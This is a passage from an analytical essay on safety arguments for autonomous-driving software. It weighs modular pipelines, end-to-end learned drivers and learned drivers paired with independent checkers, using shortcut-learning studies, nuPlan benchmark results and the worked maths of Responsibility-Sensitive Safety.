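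A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the human driver's action in the recordings without being the reason for it. Raw video contains many more such patterns than a short list of objects does. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings, except that one network's video also shows the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. That network learns to brake when the light is on. It predicts the recorded braking very well but drives badly, because on the road the light doesn't come on until the car is already braking.

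The same thing happens with less artificial inputs. De Haan and colleagues report results from another team, which trained two networks in a realistic video game and gave one of them the car's past positions as an extra input. That network predicted recorded human driving better, so a team that tested only on recordings would have chosen it. But when it drove by itself, it collided about twice as often as the other on average, although the results varied widely.

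In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2023), Li, Yu and colleagues at Nvidia and Nanjing University replaced all the camera images given to VAD, a modular end-to-end research system, with blanks. Its perception stage failed completely, but its planned paths became only slightly worse. They also trained a small network that received only the car's own motion and a route command, with no images. Its average path error was 0.35 metres, compared with 0.37 for VAD.

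Li and colleagues attribute much of this to the benchmark, in which the car is driving straight ahead 73.9% of the time, so continuing at the same speed is usually right. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how commercial cars drive. It does show that a visible object list guarantees less than Koopman's wiretap might suggest. Anyone watching VAD's perception stage would have seen it fail, but the planned path hardly depended on that stage's output. In a conventional pipeline, a planner that works from the object list cannot respond to an object that isn't on it, so the list shows engineers what information the planner had.

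Later work has reduced the problem but not removed it. In *Decoupling Scene Perception and Ego Status*, Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025) describe networks that "drive by inertia", and they built one with separate branches for the scene and for the car's own motion. When they set the speed input to zero, the average path error rose from 0.61 to 5.54 metres for VAD and from 0.47 to 4.08 metres for their own network. Any planner should respond somewhat to its own speed, so blanking the cameras is the more telling test, but an error of four metres is still large.

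Having a model write out its reasoning may not solve the problem either. Oh and Lee (2026), in *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason*, trained small vision-language models on videos of accidents. Before choosing whether to stop, slow down or continue, the models had to explain what would have prevented the accident. This training made most of them more likely to brake. But when the researchers masked objects in the video, the models changed their decisions about as often for irrelevant objects as for the ones that had caused the accident, while people changed theirs only when the cause was masked.

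These studies support part of what Muñoz says. End-to-end systems learn shortcuts, and common tests can miss them. None of the studies compares the number of malfunctions in end-to-end systems and modular pipelines, so his claim that end-to-end systems have more remains untested. A learned pedestrian detector in a modular pipeline could also rely on a shortcut, such as responding to the zebra crossing under a person's feet.

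### The problem of specifying a pedestrian

The main objection to this view is also based on learned detectors. ISO 26262 calls for a complete specification of every component, and nobody can write one for recognising a pedestrian. A rule about upright figures with two legs misses a person sitting in a wheelchair, wearing a long coat or lying in the road. Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki concede that such perception may be "inherently unspecifiable", because people learn categories like "pedestrian" partly from examples, and that it may require machine learning.

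Modular pipelines with learned perception had therefore already broken the standard's assumptions before anyone removed the modules. By the 2018 scores, losing the specification alone rules out half of the standard's verification and testing methods, and a neural detector is also hard to interpret. A supporter of end-to-end driving can argue that the pipeline's safety case always had a gap at perception, the stage on which everything later depends.

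Defenders of separate parts can reply that if only perception lacks a specification, engineers know where the gap is. They can measure how often the detector misses a pedestrian, as Borg and colleagues did, and they can still specify planning completely and test it with artificial object lists. In a single network, uncertainty about what counts as a pedestrian is mixed with uncertainty about what the car will do, and no test can separate the two cleanly.

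Separate parts also make it easier to apply two of the remedies that Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki suggest, because one part produces a list of pedestrians that can be filtered or compared. The first remedy is a partial specification. If no pedestrian is more than nine feet tall, a simple filter can remove taller "pedestrians" from the detector's output. The second is to run two detectors trained on different data and treat any disagreement as a warning. They also suggest a "safety envelope" of known safe behaviours, from which the learned component may choose. This needs no object list, so it can also constrain an end-to-end network. They consider such protection necessary at high integrity levels, because better training data alone is unlikely to make the error rate low enough.

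The reply has limits, because knowing that the gap is in perception does not contain the harm it could cause. If the detector misses a pedestrian, even a perfectly verified planner will drive on. The gap also grows as developers use learning in more stages. Nobody can fully specify how to tell whether a person waiting at the kerb is about to step out, so learned prediction has the same problem as learned perception. Once planning is learned too, most of the pipeline lacks a complete specification, and the main remaining advantage is that people can read the messages between its parts.

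Joint training puts that advantage at risk as well. Mathias Pillin, the technology chief of Bosch's mobility division, told a conference in Vienna in 2025 that cars need "a structured architecture in the middle". Bosch's design keeps separate blocks for perception, fusion and planning but can train them together, and the interfaces between them adapt during training. Yoshida reports that Pillin gave no clear answer when someone in the audience asked how interpretable those interfaces are.

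## The case for one network trained on the whole task

Bosch wants to keep a structure in the middle of the software, but Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, thinks such a structure limits how well a car can drive. In a June 2026 talk, *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla*, he granted that a modular system "sounds nice on paper" but said its "overall ceiling is quite low". Wayve's chief executive, Alex Kendall, argued similarly in a 2025 interview with Sequoia Capital, *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*, that learning from data is beating hand-written code in robotics, as it already has in language and games.

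### Judgements that are hard to write as rules

Elluswamy's favourite example, described in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future* (2025), is a Tesla that crossed into the oncoming lane to avoid a large puddle. A programmer could write one rule against entering the oncoming lane and another against driving through puddles, but would then need a way to decide between them. The right choice depends on the size of the puddle, whether a car is coming, and whether the road is visible far enough ahead to tell. Conventional planners give each drawback a numerical penalty and choose the path with the lowest total, but Elluswamy argues that the right penalties are very hard to write down.

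Elluswamy calls these choices "mini-trolley problems", after the philosophers' puzzle about choosing between two harms, according to Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving*. Even ordinary braking involves one. Braking earlier makes the ride more comfortable but slower, and the best compromise changes with speed and situation. He thinks a network trained on human driving learns the compromises people make.

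This is a good argument that hand-written rules produce clumsy driving. It is weaker on safety, because many of the examples concern comfort or courtesy, while a safety rule such as "do not hit the pedestrian" is easy to state. Recordings of human drivers also include their faults, so a network that learns from them how to treat puddles also learns to roll past stop signs.

### What the planner never receives

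Elluswamy also calls the interface between perception and planning "ill-defined" and says that it can lose critical information. He illustrates this with two videos. In one, a Tesla waits while chickens cross the road, including a straggler. In the other, the car backs up and drives around geese standing on the road. The clue to what the birds intend is in how their legs move, which an object list of each animal's class, position and speed leaves out. Engineers could add leg movement to the list, but in a February 2026 talk with the same title as the June one, Elluswamy asked whether they were supposed to build "a chicken leg detector".

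*A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (2020) argues that once a system has reduced the scene to object locations, the planner can no longer draw indirect conclusions from the rest of the image. Hawke, Kendall and their colleagues give the example of a pedestrian walking a bicycle, who may not fit any category in a fixed set. They add that engineers can hardly show that any hand-designed description of a scene contains all the information needed for every decision.

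A prediction module that finishes before planning begins cannot account for how other drivers will respond to what the car does. A driver in the next lane, for example, may slow down only if the car starts to merge. Information about uncertainty can also get lost between modules. Object lists can include probabilities, as Autoware's do. Elluswamy accepts that this is technically possible but doubts that it works well in practice.

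All of this counts against narrow, hand-designed interfaces, but developers can avoid those without removing the modules. A perception module can also pass on descriptions it has learned, as Waymo's probably does.

### How joint training corrects every stage

When a team trains a detector separately from the rest of the driving system, they score it against labelled images. A simple detection score treats two missed pedestrians alike, even if one is in the car's path and the other is behind a fence. Joint training weights each mistake by its effect on the driving.

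Suppose an encoder with parameters θ turns the sensor data *o* into features *z*, and a planner turns *z* into a path *p*. The loss *L* is the squared distance between *p* and the path the human drove. Training adjusts the encoder according to the chain rule:

∂*L*/∂θ = ∂*L*/∂*p* · ∂*p*/∂*z* · ∂*z*/∂θ

The first term describes how the path was wrong, the second how much the path depends on each feature, and the third how the encoder's parameters affect those features. If the network drives towards a pedestrian because the encoder represented her poorly, the path error is large and the encoder receives a large correction. The pedestrian behind the fence hardly affects the path, so representing her poorly leads to almost no correction. Elluswamy describes this as gradients flowing "all the way from controls to sensor inputs".

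Ullrich and colleagues say end-to-end designs counter both mismatched objectives and errors that build up from one stage to the next. But neither Elluswamy's 2025 talk nor Kendall's interview includes a measurement of how much joint training improves driving. The argument applies equally to modular end-to-end systems. "You can still have modules and train things end-to-end," Waymo's Dragomir Anguelov said in an interview quoted by Understanding AI.

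Elluswamy also mentions that a single network takes a predictable time to run, while conventional code branches and so can take longer in some scenes than in others. This directly helps the safety argument because, in the example of the pedestrian at night, a team could rely on the 0.8 seconds it had allowed for the network.

### Rules and the long tail

Much of the risk in driving comes from a long tail of rare situations. Kendall described one from that day's drive, in which a road worker at a pedestrian crossing was rolling out something like a carpet in front of the road but did not want to step out. The car had to decide whether it could pass without yielding. A programmer would be unlikely to have anticipated that case.

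Elluswamy's most impressive example is a crash on a slippery motorway. The car ahead spun away from the Tesla's path, hit a barrier and bounced back. The Tesla began braking fairly hard, at roughly 4 metres per second squared, before the other car reached the barrier. A rule that brakes for objects on a collision course would have reacted later, because the other car was still heading away.

Elluswamy attributes this to rare events collected from Tesla's fleet, which can produce the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day. Software in the cars picks out the unusual moments. Wayve fills some gaps with synthetic video of near-collisions and sudden cut-ins, which are too rare or dangerous to record, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Elluswamy also thinks a large network trained on all these cases together can avoid the "whack-a-mole problem", in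 which fixing one behaviour breaks another.

Kendall's evidence is how quickly Wayve's system adapts to new countries. When the company moved from the UK to the US, the system needed hundreds of hours of new data to come within 10% of its best performance. He says each new market has needed much less data than the one before, because the network had already learned some of what it needed, such as how to drive on the right by the time it reached Germany.

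Learned drivers also have a long-tail problem. Nebot and Berrio Perez point out that recordings contain few examples of rare events and that people respond to them inconsistently, so a network trained only by imitation can struggle with them. A video of one good reaction doesn't show how often the same network gets such cases wrong. Kendall said there are "loads" of corner cases that still trouble Wayve's cars.

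### Testing the car as a whole

The safety argument for a single network is that people are harmed by how the whole car drives. An incomplete object list hurts someone only if the car then drives badly. ISO 26262 already sets its safety goals for the whole vehicle, and a car could pass every module's tests and still hit someone because an engineer wrote a requirement wrongly. On this view, tests of the parts were always indirect evidence of safety, and developers should judge the car by how it drives.

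Elluswamy comes close to this position when he says that Tesla's network can also report objects and traffic lights, but that "the only thing that actually matters in the car" is the control actions. Kendall wants a "behavioral safety case", though he adds that developers "can't just pump more data in and hope that hallucinations go away". Hawke and colleagues expected safety to rest partly on the design of the whole system and partly on a large and changing body of evidence from driving. They compared this with medicine, which also relies on such evidence.

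Defenders of separate parts agree that the whole car needs testing, since the V model ends with that test. But they don't think it can replace tests of the parts, because it covers only the situations that arise during the test.

Tesla tests its driving network with a second network, which generates realistic video for all eight cameras and responds to the driving network's actions. In one case, an older version of the software had driven too close to a pedestrian walking a dog at night. Engineers replayed the scene with a newer version and saw it give the pedestrian more room. They can also change a recording, such as by making another car cut in. However, the simulator learns from the same kind of fleet data as the driving network, so if an event is missing from the data, both networks may fail to learn it. Elluswamy considers evaluation the hardest of Tesla's problems and warns that a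 network's results on recorded driving "might look amazing" without carrying over to the road.

### What closed-loop benchmarks found

In 2023 the best public evidence favoured rule-based planners. *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2023) compared planners on 1,118 scenarios of 15 seconds each in nuPlan, a simulator built from 1,300 hours of recorded driving. The planner controlled the car, and in the main test the surrounding cars reacted to it. Each scenario was scored from 0 to 100 for progress, comfort and safe distances, and a collision usually reduced the score to zero.

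Their own planner, PDM-Closed, used no learning at all. It built on the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula more than twenty years old that sets the car's acceleration:

d*v*/d*t* = *a* [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)^δ − (*s*\*/*s*)²]

Here *v* is the car's speed, *v*₀ its target speed, *s* the gap to the vehicle ahead and *s*\* the safety margin, while *a* and δ are constants. The car accelerates unless it is near its target speed or close to the vehicle ahead. PDM-Closed applied the formula with five target speeds and three positions in the lane, simulated all 15 combinations for four seconds and chose the best. It scored 92 and the plain formula scored 77, while the best learned planner scored 72.

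The comparison favoured PDM-Closed because its method of choosing between paths closely resembled the benchmark's scoring, and because the simulated traffic followed the same formula as the planner. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents the nuPlan benchmark, warns that this similarity may give formula-based planners an unfair advantage. The simulator also gave every planner a detailed map and the exact position of every object, so the study compared only planners, not complete driving systems.

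Learned planners have since caught up on the standard test. *Mosaic* (Le Large, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reports the following scores, all with reacting traffic. The last column comes from interPlan, a benchmark of unusual and highly interactive scenarios.

| Planner | How it chooses a path | Standard scenarios | Unusual scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rules | 92.1 | 41.2 |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.4 | 24.7 |
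| FlowDrive | Learned | 85.4 | 37.0 |
| GIGAFLOW | Learned, by reinforcement | 93.8 | Not reported |
| Mosaic | Picks between a rule-based planner and a partly learned one | 94.2 | 54.1 |

The last column counts against the long-tail argument that rules fail in unusual situations. PDM-Closed scored higher there than both learned planners with a reported result, and the combination scored highest. *RAD-LAD* (2026) likewise notes that many leading learned planners struggle to match PDM-Closed's reliability.

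*nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) replaced the formula-driven cars with cars controlled by a network trained on real traffic. On a set of hard scenarios, PDM-Closed's score fell from 75.2 to 67.3, while the learned Diffusion Planner's rose from 68.8 to 75.7. The new traffic does seem more realistic, since a car that repeated the human driver's recorded path scored 69 among the old cars and 86 among the new ones. But researchers had built the hard set from scenarios in which PDM-Closed does badly. The new traffic also comes from the same family of models as the Diffusion Planner, which may now have the unfair advantage. On randomly chosen scenarios, PDM-Closed still led by 90.6 to 88.5.

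All these planners received perfect information about their surroundings, which no car has. Studies of complete end-to-end networks mostly compare them with one another. The simplest baselines on the NAVSIM benchmark, for example, are a planner that holds a constant speed and direction and a small network whose only input is the car's own motion. Look (2026) made a more direct comparison in *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*. He kept the perception stages of UniAD, the modular end-to-end system from 2023, and replaced its learned planner with each of sixteen textbook planners in turn. He ran the tests in HUGSIM, which generates camera images from reconstructions of real drives and adds other cars.

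UniAD's own planner scored 32.0 out of 100 over 436 scenarios. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher, and the best reached 41.8. In the 80 scenarios with a stationary car, UniAD's planner hit the car 31 times and the best textbook planner hit it 13 times. That planner had no advantage against cars that steered straight at it, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which did not include the turn.

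UniAD's planner works from learned features, which hold more information than the object lists, forecasts and road outlines that the textbook planners are given, yet it drove worse than the best of them. This weakens the argument about lost information, since the extra information helps only if the network has learned to use it.

Newer networks do better. WA-JEPA, a learned model from 2026, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios. TerraTransfer++ reached 54.7, but on a different version of the test, so the comparison is rough. Its developers call it "demonstration-free", meaning it does not learn by copying recorded drivers. GIGAFLOW, the best purely learned planner in the nuPlan table, also relies on reinforcement learning. These two results suggest that learned planners improve most when developers go beyond imitation, which fits poorly with Elluswamy's claim that cars get their values from human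 data. None of these comparisons includes Tesla's or Wayve's software, so they don't measure how well either company's cars drive.

### Correlations instead of causes

A network trained by imitation learns what human drivers did, but the recordings do not show why. The dashboard light that came on whenever the driver braked was an artificial case, but traffic contains similar ones. The blog qwagrox gives the example of a driver who brakes just after the brake lights of the car ahead come on. Often both cars are braking for a red traffic light. A network that has learned only to follow brake lights may brake hard when the driver ahead slows for no good reason. More dangerously, it may fail to stop at a red light when there is no car ahead.

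Dauner and colleagues measured a similar effect. They trained a small network to forecast the human driver's path from the car's current motion, then added the car's motion over the previous two seconds as an input. The network's forecasting score rose from 69 to 72, but its driving score fell from 51 to 38. Look lists other shortcuts that researchers have found in learned planners, including copying the driver's previous action and depending on the route's target point.

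Elluswamy estimates that 30 seconds of input amounts to about two billion tokens, the small units of data that a network processes. The network has to reduce these to two outputs, steering and acceleration. With so much input, many patterns will match the driver's actions by accident. He gives the example of a network that brakes because tree branches are shaking.

His main remedy is varied data from the fleet. This can work only if the recordings show the cause and the coincidence occurring separately. To learn that branches don't matter, the network needs recordings of windy days on which nobody brakes. More recordings of cars following each other to a red light would not teach it what to do when it arrives first. Reinforcement learning addresses the problem more directly, because a network that runs the red light in simulation receives a penalty, provided the simulator produces that situation.

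### Easier to debug

Elluswamy conceded that modular software was "so much easier to debug." That concession is more serious than it sounds, because engineers need to know which part caused a failure for a safety case as well as for debugging. In Look's experiment, UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of them, the best textbook planner completed the route using the same perception, so Look could attribute those crashes to the learned planner. He could make this substitution only because UniAD's perception produced readable outputs.

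Elluswamy answers that Tesla's engineers can have the network produce extra outputs, such as a 3D reconstruction of the scene or a written explanation, and use them to look for the mistake. Those outputs may not show what actually caused the car to drive as it did. He also argues that modular systems are easier only at first and then reach a low limit on performance.

Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, makes almost the same criticism of Tesla's approach. He told Understanding AI that a single large network "makes it very easy to get started" but is "wildly inadequate" for safe, full autonomy at scale. Waymo's three-module system runs a much larger driverless service than Tesla's. So far, this is evidence against the claim that modules severely limit how good a system can get, at least when developers train the modules together.

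Kendall also says many people still ask for end-to-end AI "with hard constraints or with safety guarantees", but he thinks combining a learned system with a rule-based one often gives "the worst of both worlds" or just adds cost and complexity. Yet the 2021 paper he co-wrote proposed separate safety methods alongside the network.

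## The case for a learned driver with an independent checker

Waymo, Mobileye, Nvidia and General Motors (GM) all favour combining a learned network with a separate checker, the kind of combination that Kendall doubts. The network proposes where the car should go, and the checker tests each proposed path while the car drives and can reject it. If the checker works, nobody has to explain how the network chose its path, and engineers can build much of the safety case around the checker.

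Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs Waymo's onboard software, said the company had tried pure end-to-end systems and found them "not able to meet our safety bar at the scale that we operate". He said even the best models hallucinate, and a car cannot go back and try again when that happens. The interview appeared in August 2026 in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, which gives no test results for those systems. The article also points out that the standards Waymo wants would favour Waymo, because newer rivals lack its years of driving data.

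Nvidia sells to many carmakers and has less reason to hold rivals back, but its researchers see a similar problem. Marco Pavone, its head of autonomous-vehicle research, said in Nvidia's announcement of its Halos safety system that end-to-end designs "preclude traditional compositional design and verification". A PwC consultant told a Japanese industry summit in September 2026 that most developers now combine an end-to-end network with rule-based safety constraints, according to Nikkei Business's *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (2026).

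### How a checker handles one path

In the example of the pedestrian at night, the car is travelling at 60 km/h and she steps out 50 metres ahead. With a checker on board, the software goes through these steps several times a second:

1. The network turns the latest sensor data into a path, for example one that holds 60 km/h for the next few seconds.
2. The checker receives the path, the car's speed and a description of the surroundings, such as a list of objects with their positions and speeds.
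3. The checker projects the car and the pedestrian forward in time and tests whether they come too close. It may also test whether the tyres could follow the path and whether the path stays on the road.
4. If the path passes, the controller follows it until the next one arrives.
5. If the path fails, the car needs something else to do.

Designs differ most in what the car does after the checker rejects a path. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026), the car keeps to its lane and slows down. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), the car looks for another path that passes the check and brakes if it finds none. This emergency braking does not have to pass the check, so it carries less assurance than an approved path.

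Braking takes 25 metres, and the car travels nearly 7 metres more if the checker takes 0.1 seconds and the brakes 0.3 seconds to respond. The checker can therefore leave the network in charge until the pedestrian is about 32 metres away, and from then on it must reject any path that does not include braking. It only has to calculate the last moment at which braking still works, which is a much simpler problem than driving well.

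A checker of this kind restores one missing part of the safety argument. Engineers can feed artificial object lists to the checker, as they did to the pipeline's planner, and confirm that it rejects every path that would hit a pedestrian. ISO 26262 also allows a requirement to be split between independent subsystems, so the network might be held to a lower integrity level than it would be alone.

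*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) lists other monitors, which either flag inputs unlike the training data or try to predict when the network is about to fail. Its own monitor compares the path from a vision-language-action model with the manoeuvre described in the model's written reasoning. This can catch cases where the reasoning says to stop but the path continues, but it may miss errors caused by misreading the scene, because the reasoning and the path can both be wrong and still match.

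### Waymo, Nvidia and GM

Waymo's three jointly trained modules pass learned features to one another. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (December 2025) explains that the same model also produces readable outputs, such as objects, their attributes and the layout of the road. Waymo uses these for simulation, training feedback and safety checks during the drive. A separate onboard layer then verifies the paths the learned driver generates.

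In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, published in August 2026, Waymo says the validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. The company calls this design "non-negotiable" for Level 4 driving at scale. Waymo does not explain in either post what the car does after a path is rejected or how often this happens, so outsiders cannot tell how much of its safety record is due to the layer.

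Nvidia runs two complete driving systems side by side. One is Alpamayo, the vision-language-action model, and the other is a classical stack that Nvidia describes as safety-certified, with its own perception and planning. According to TechInformed's *CES 2026* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said in January 2026 that a "policy and safety evaluator" hands over to the "simpler, safer guardrail system" when the car is "not very confident" in a situation. At the September summit, Nvidia's Matt Cragun described an arbitration layer that evaluates the paths from both systems in real time and selects one.

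These two descriptions could refer to the same component, but they involve different tests. A switch that depends on the network's confidence fails when the network is confident and wrong, whereas a layer that examines the paths themselves can still reject a bad one. Mosaic's lead in the nuPlan comparison is some public evidence that selecting between paths helps, at least when perception is perfect.

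GM's guardrails test each path against physics, the drivable space and safety margins. Pratik Agarwal, GM's director of onboard autonomy, does not think they are enough by themselves. In *Compound AI*, Agarwal (2026) describes an end-to-end network with guardrails as a "middle step" that improves safety but leaves the system hard to inspect and validate. GM's design therefore also has perception stages that produce readable objects and maps, which both the path generator and the guardrails can use. GM expects less of checkers than Waymo does, and its design restores some of the structure that a checker might have made unnecessary.

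### Mobileye's case for compound systems

Mobileye, an Israeli company that supplies driver-assistance chips and software to carmakers, has made the most detailed argument for the middle view. Three weeks after Musk's live-streamed drive, its technology chief and chief executive called the end-to-end approach "neither necessary nor sufficient" (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2023), *Are we on the edge of a “ChatGPT moment” for autonomous driving?*). They prefer what they call a compound AI system, in which several specialised models and some ordinary code each do one job. Their favourite comparison is with ChatGPT, which multiplies 3,456 by 3,678 by writing a short program instead of predicting the digits (Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz (2024), *Autonomous decisions*).

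One objection from Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz is that imitation teaches a network to copy common mistakes. A network trained on recordings learns to maximise P(*y* | *x*), the probability of the path *y* that a human took, given the preceding video *x*. If Elluswamy is right that only 0.5% of drivers come to a full stop at a stop sign, the best possible imitator gives a 99.5% probability to rolling through. More recordings only reinforce this. Their 2024 slides, *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, call this the "AV alignment" problem (AV stands for autonomous vehicle), in which training rewards common but incorrect behaviour over correct behaviour that is rare.

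Developers can remove the rolling stops from the recordings. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz answer that someone then has to write code to decide which recordings to remove. This moves the hand-written rules from the car to data preparation, where they think bugs may be harder to find.

This objection is sound against pure imitation but weaker against a network refined by reinforcement learning, because the reward can penalise a rolling stop. Even then, someone has to define a proper stop when writing the reward, and the trained network may still fail to make one. A checker applies that definition to every path while the car is driving.

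Their second argument is statistical. A learned system's error has two sources. Approximation error, or bias, occurs when the system's design cannot represent everything that matters, as when an object list leaves out how a chicken's legs are moving. Generalisation error, or variance, occurs when the system fits its training examples but handles new cases badly. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz accept that dividing the software into parts adds some bias, but they say each part then needs far less data, a claim they had supported with a proof in 2016. They cite Waymo's cars as evidence that the bias can be small enough for safe driving.

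Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also doubt that a fleet can collect enough data to deal with the long tail of rare failures. In their example, 1,000 kinds of failure each occur once in a billion hours, so the car fails once in a million hours. A million cars, each driving an hour a day, meet one such failure a day. To make the car ten times safer, engineers must fix 900 of the 1,000 kinds, which they estimate would take about three years. On their own assumptions it would take more than six, because the remaining failures turn up less often as engineers fix the others. The example depends on how many kinds of failure exist, which they admit no one knows.

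More recently, in *Driving The Long Tail*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) have argued that a low average failure rate would not be enough. A car might fail every time it meets a fallen motorcyclist lying in the road, facing the traffic. The situation is so rare that it hardly affects the average, but they consider such a systematic failure a disaster for safety. They propose an AI agent that looks for these failures and retrains the network on them. This improves the learned parts, which shows that Mobileye does not expect a checker to make up for a poor driver.

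### Two failures instead of one

Mobileye's own checker is one of three systems. Three systems can vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether to brake, but not on the shape of a lane, because all three may give different answers. Mobileye therefore gives them different jobs. The Primary proposes an answer, the Guardian checks whether it is valid, and the car uses the Fallback's answer if the Guardian rejects the Primary's.

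Having three systems means that one failure alone does no harm. If only the Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects its answer and the Fallback takes over. If only the Guardian is wrong, it may reject a good answer, but the Fallback's answer is also good. Suppose each system has a probability ε of failing in a given hour. Harm requires at least two systems to fail together, and there are three possible pairs, so the combined probability is at most about 3ε². If ε is one in 1,000, the combination fails about three times in a million hours.

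That result holds only if the failures are independent. Suppose the Guardian misses one in ten of the Primary's failures, perhaps because both rely on the same camera. The combination then fails about once in 10,000 hours, roughly thirty times as often as it would with independent failures. The arithmetic is correct, but whether it applies to a real car depends almost entirely on what the three systems share.

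| Company | What proposes the path | What tests it | What the test shares with the driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Jointly trained modules | A separate "AI-based" layer | Probably much of the perception, since the learned driver also produces signals for validation |
| Nvidia | Alpamayo and a classical stack | An arbitration layer | The two stacks have separate software; the arbitration layer's inputs are unclear |
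| GM | A learned path generator | Guardrails | Readable perception outputs |
| Mobileye | The Primary | The Guardian | As little as possible, by design |

### The safe distance in RSS

A checker needs a definition of "too close". *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) gives the best-known one, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which is based on the legal duty to take reasonable care. No car can avoid every accident, because a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if a neighbouring car swerves into it. RSS is therefore meant to ensure that a car never causes one. Its rules cover hitting someone from behind, cutting in, right of way and poor visibility, and they require a car to avoid an accident whenever it can do so without causing another.

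The rule for following another car starts from the worst case. The car ahead suddenly brakes as hard as it ever reasonably would, at *b*_max. Starting from speed *v*_f, it stops after *v*_f² / 2*b*_max. The car behind, travelling at *v*_r, needs a response time ρ before it brakes. In the worst case it spends that time accelerating at *a*, so it covers *v*_rρ + ½*a*ρ² and reaches a speed of *v*_r + *a*ρ. It then brakes at *b*_min, the gentlest braking the rule allows, and travels a further (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*_min. The gap must cover the difference between the two cars' stopping distances:

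*d* = *v*_rρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v*_r + *a*ρ)² / 2*b*_min − *v*_f² / 2*b*_max

If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The formula compares only the cars' final positions, which is enough because the rear car brakes more gently. Once the two speeds match, the car ahead is slower from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both have stopped.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with ρ = 0.5 s, *a* = 3 m/s², *b*_min = 4 m/s² and *b*_max = 8 m/s².

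| Step | Distance |
|---|---|
| Rear car during its response time: 20 × 0.5 + ½ × 3 × 0.5² | 10.4 m |
| Rear car while braking from 21.5 m/s: 21.5² / 8 | 57.8 m |
| Minus the front car's stopping distance: 20² / 16 | −25.0 m |
| Safe distance | about 43 m |

When the gap falls below 43 metres, the rear car has half a second to respond and must then brake at 4 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved that a car obeying this rule never hits the car ahead. In their proof, the car starts from a safe gap, the formula guarantees that it gets through the first dangerous moment without a collision, and the same reasoning applies to each later one. With several cars nearby, the checker works out a limit for each and applies the strictest.

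Two features make RSS suitable for checking a learned driver. It works with any planner, because it does not depend on how the planner chose the path. It also uses assumptions about the worst that other road users may reasonably do instead of learned prediction, which was one of the gaps in the modular safety case.

The guarantee holds only if its assumptions do. If the car ahead brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops after 20 metres instead of 25, and a 43-metre gap is then 5 metres too short in the worst case. Engineers could assume harder braking, but this lengthens the required gap, which reaches 68 metres if they assume that the car ahead might stop dead. With cars 5 metres long, a lane at this speed could carry about 1,500 cars an hour at the 43-metre gap and fewer than 1,000 at the 68-metre gap. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the assumed values, because those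 values determine how much risk and delay everyone on the road has to accept.

### A pedestrian nobody detected

All of this depends on the checker having an accurate list of the objects on the road. Suppose the car's perception system misses a pedestrian in dark clothes, and the network proposes a path that continues at 60 km/h. The checker compares that path with a list that doesn't include her, so the path passes every test. The proof behind RSS still holds, but only for the objects on the list.

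A checker that shares the driver's perception can catch bad planning but very little bad perception. Catching bad planning is still useful, because a good checker might have prevented at least some of the crashes in Look's tests that a textbook planner avoided with the same perception.

This objection could apply to both Waymo and GM. Waymo's December post describes one module, the world decoder, that generates both the car's paths and the signals for validating them. Waymo calls its validation layer independent, but does not say in either post whether the layer has its own perception. GM's guardrails can use the same decoded objects as the planner.

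Mobileye responds by separating the sensors. Its *True Redundancy* describes one development car that drives on cameras alone and another that drives on radar and lidar alone. A production car combines the two systems as separate channels, each of which builds its own complete model of the surroundings. Waymo's cars also carry all three kinds of sensor, but one encoder merges their data. Mobileye argues that with separate channels, the probability of both missing an object is the product of each channel's probability of missing it. If each missed one pedestrian in 1,000, both would miss the same pedestrian one time in a million.

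This reply works well for the night-time pedestrian, because lidar supplies its own light and the colour of her coat doesn't affect it. Separate channels also help when one detector has an unusual fault. For example, Mobileye's failure-finding agent might flag a camera network as possibly overlooking people whose legs are hidden, and a separately trained lidar channel may not share that fault. But neither channel can detect a child behind a parked van, and heavy rain can degrade cameras and lidar together. The rate at which both channels fail together therefore lies somewhere between one in a million and one in 1,000. Mobileye has to measure it, because multiplying the two channels' failure rates assumes that their failures are independent.

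In Tesla's camera-only cars, engineers could still add a second network trained on different data, but both networks would receive the same dark image.

### What verifies the checker

Waymo describes its validation layer as "AI-based" and says it incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI. If a learned model decides whether a path is acceptable, engineers have a second network that they cannot read or fully specify.

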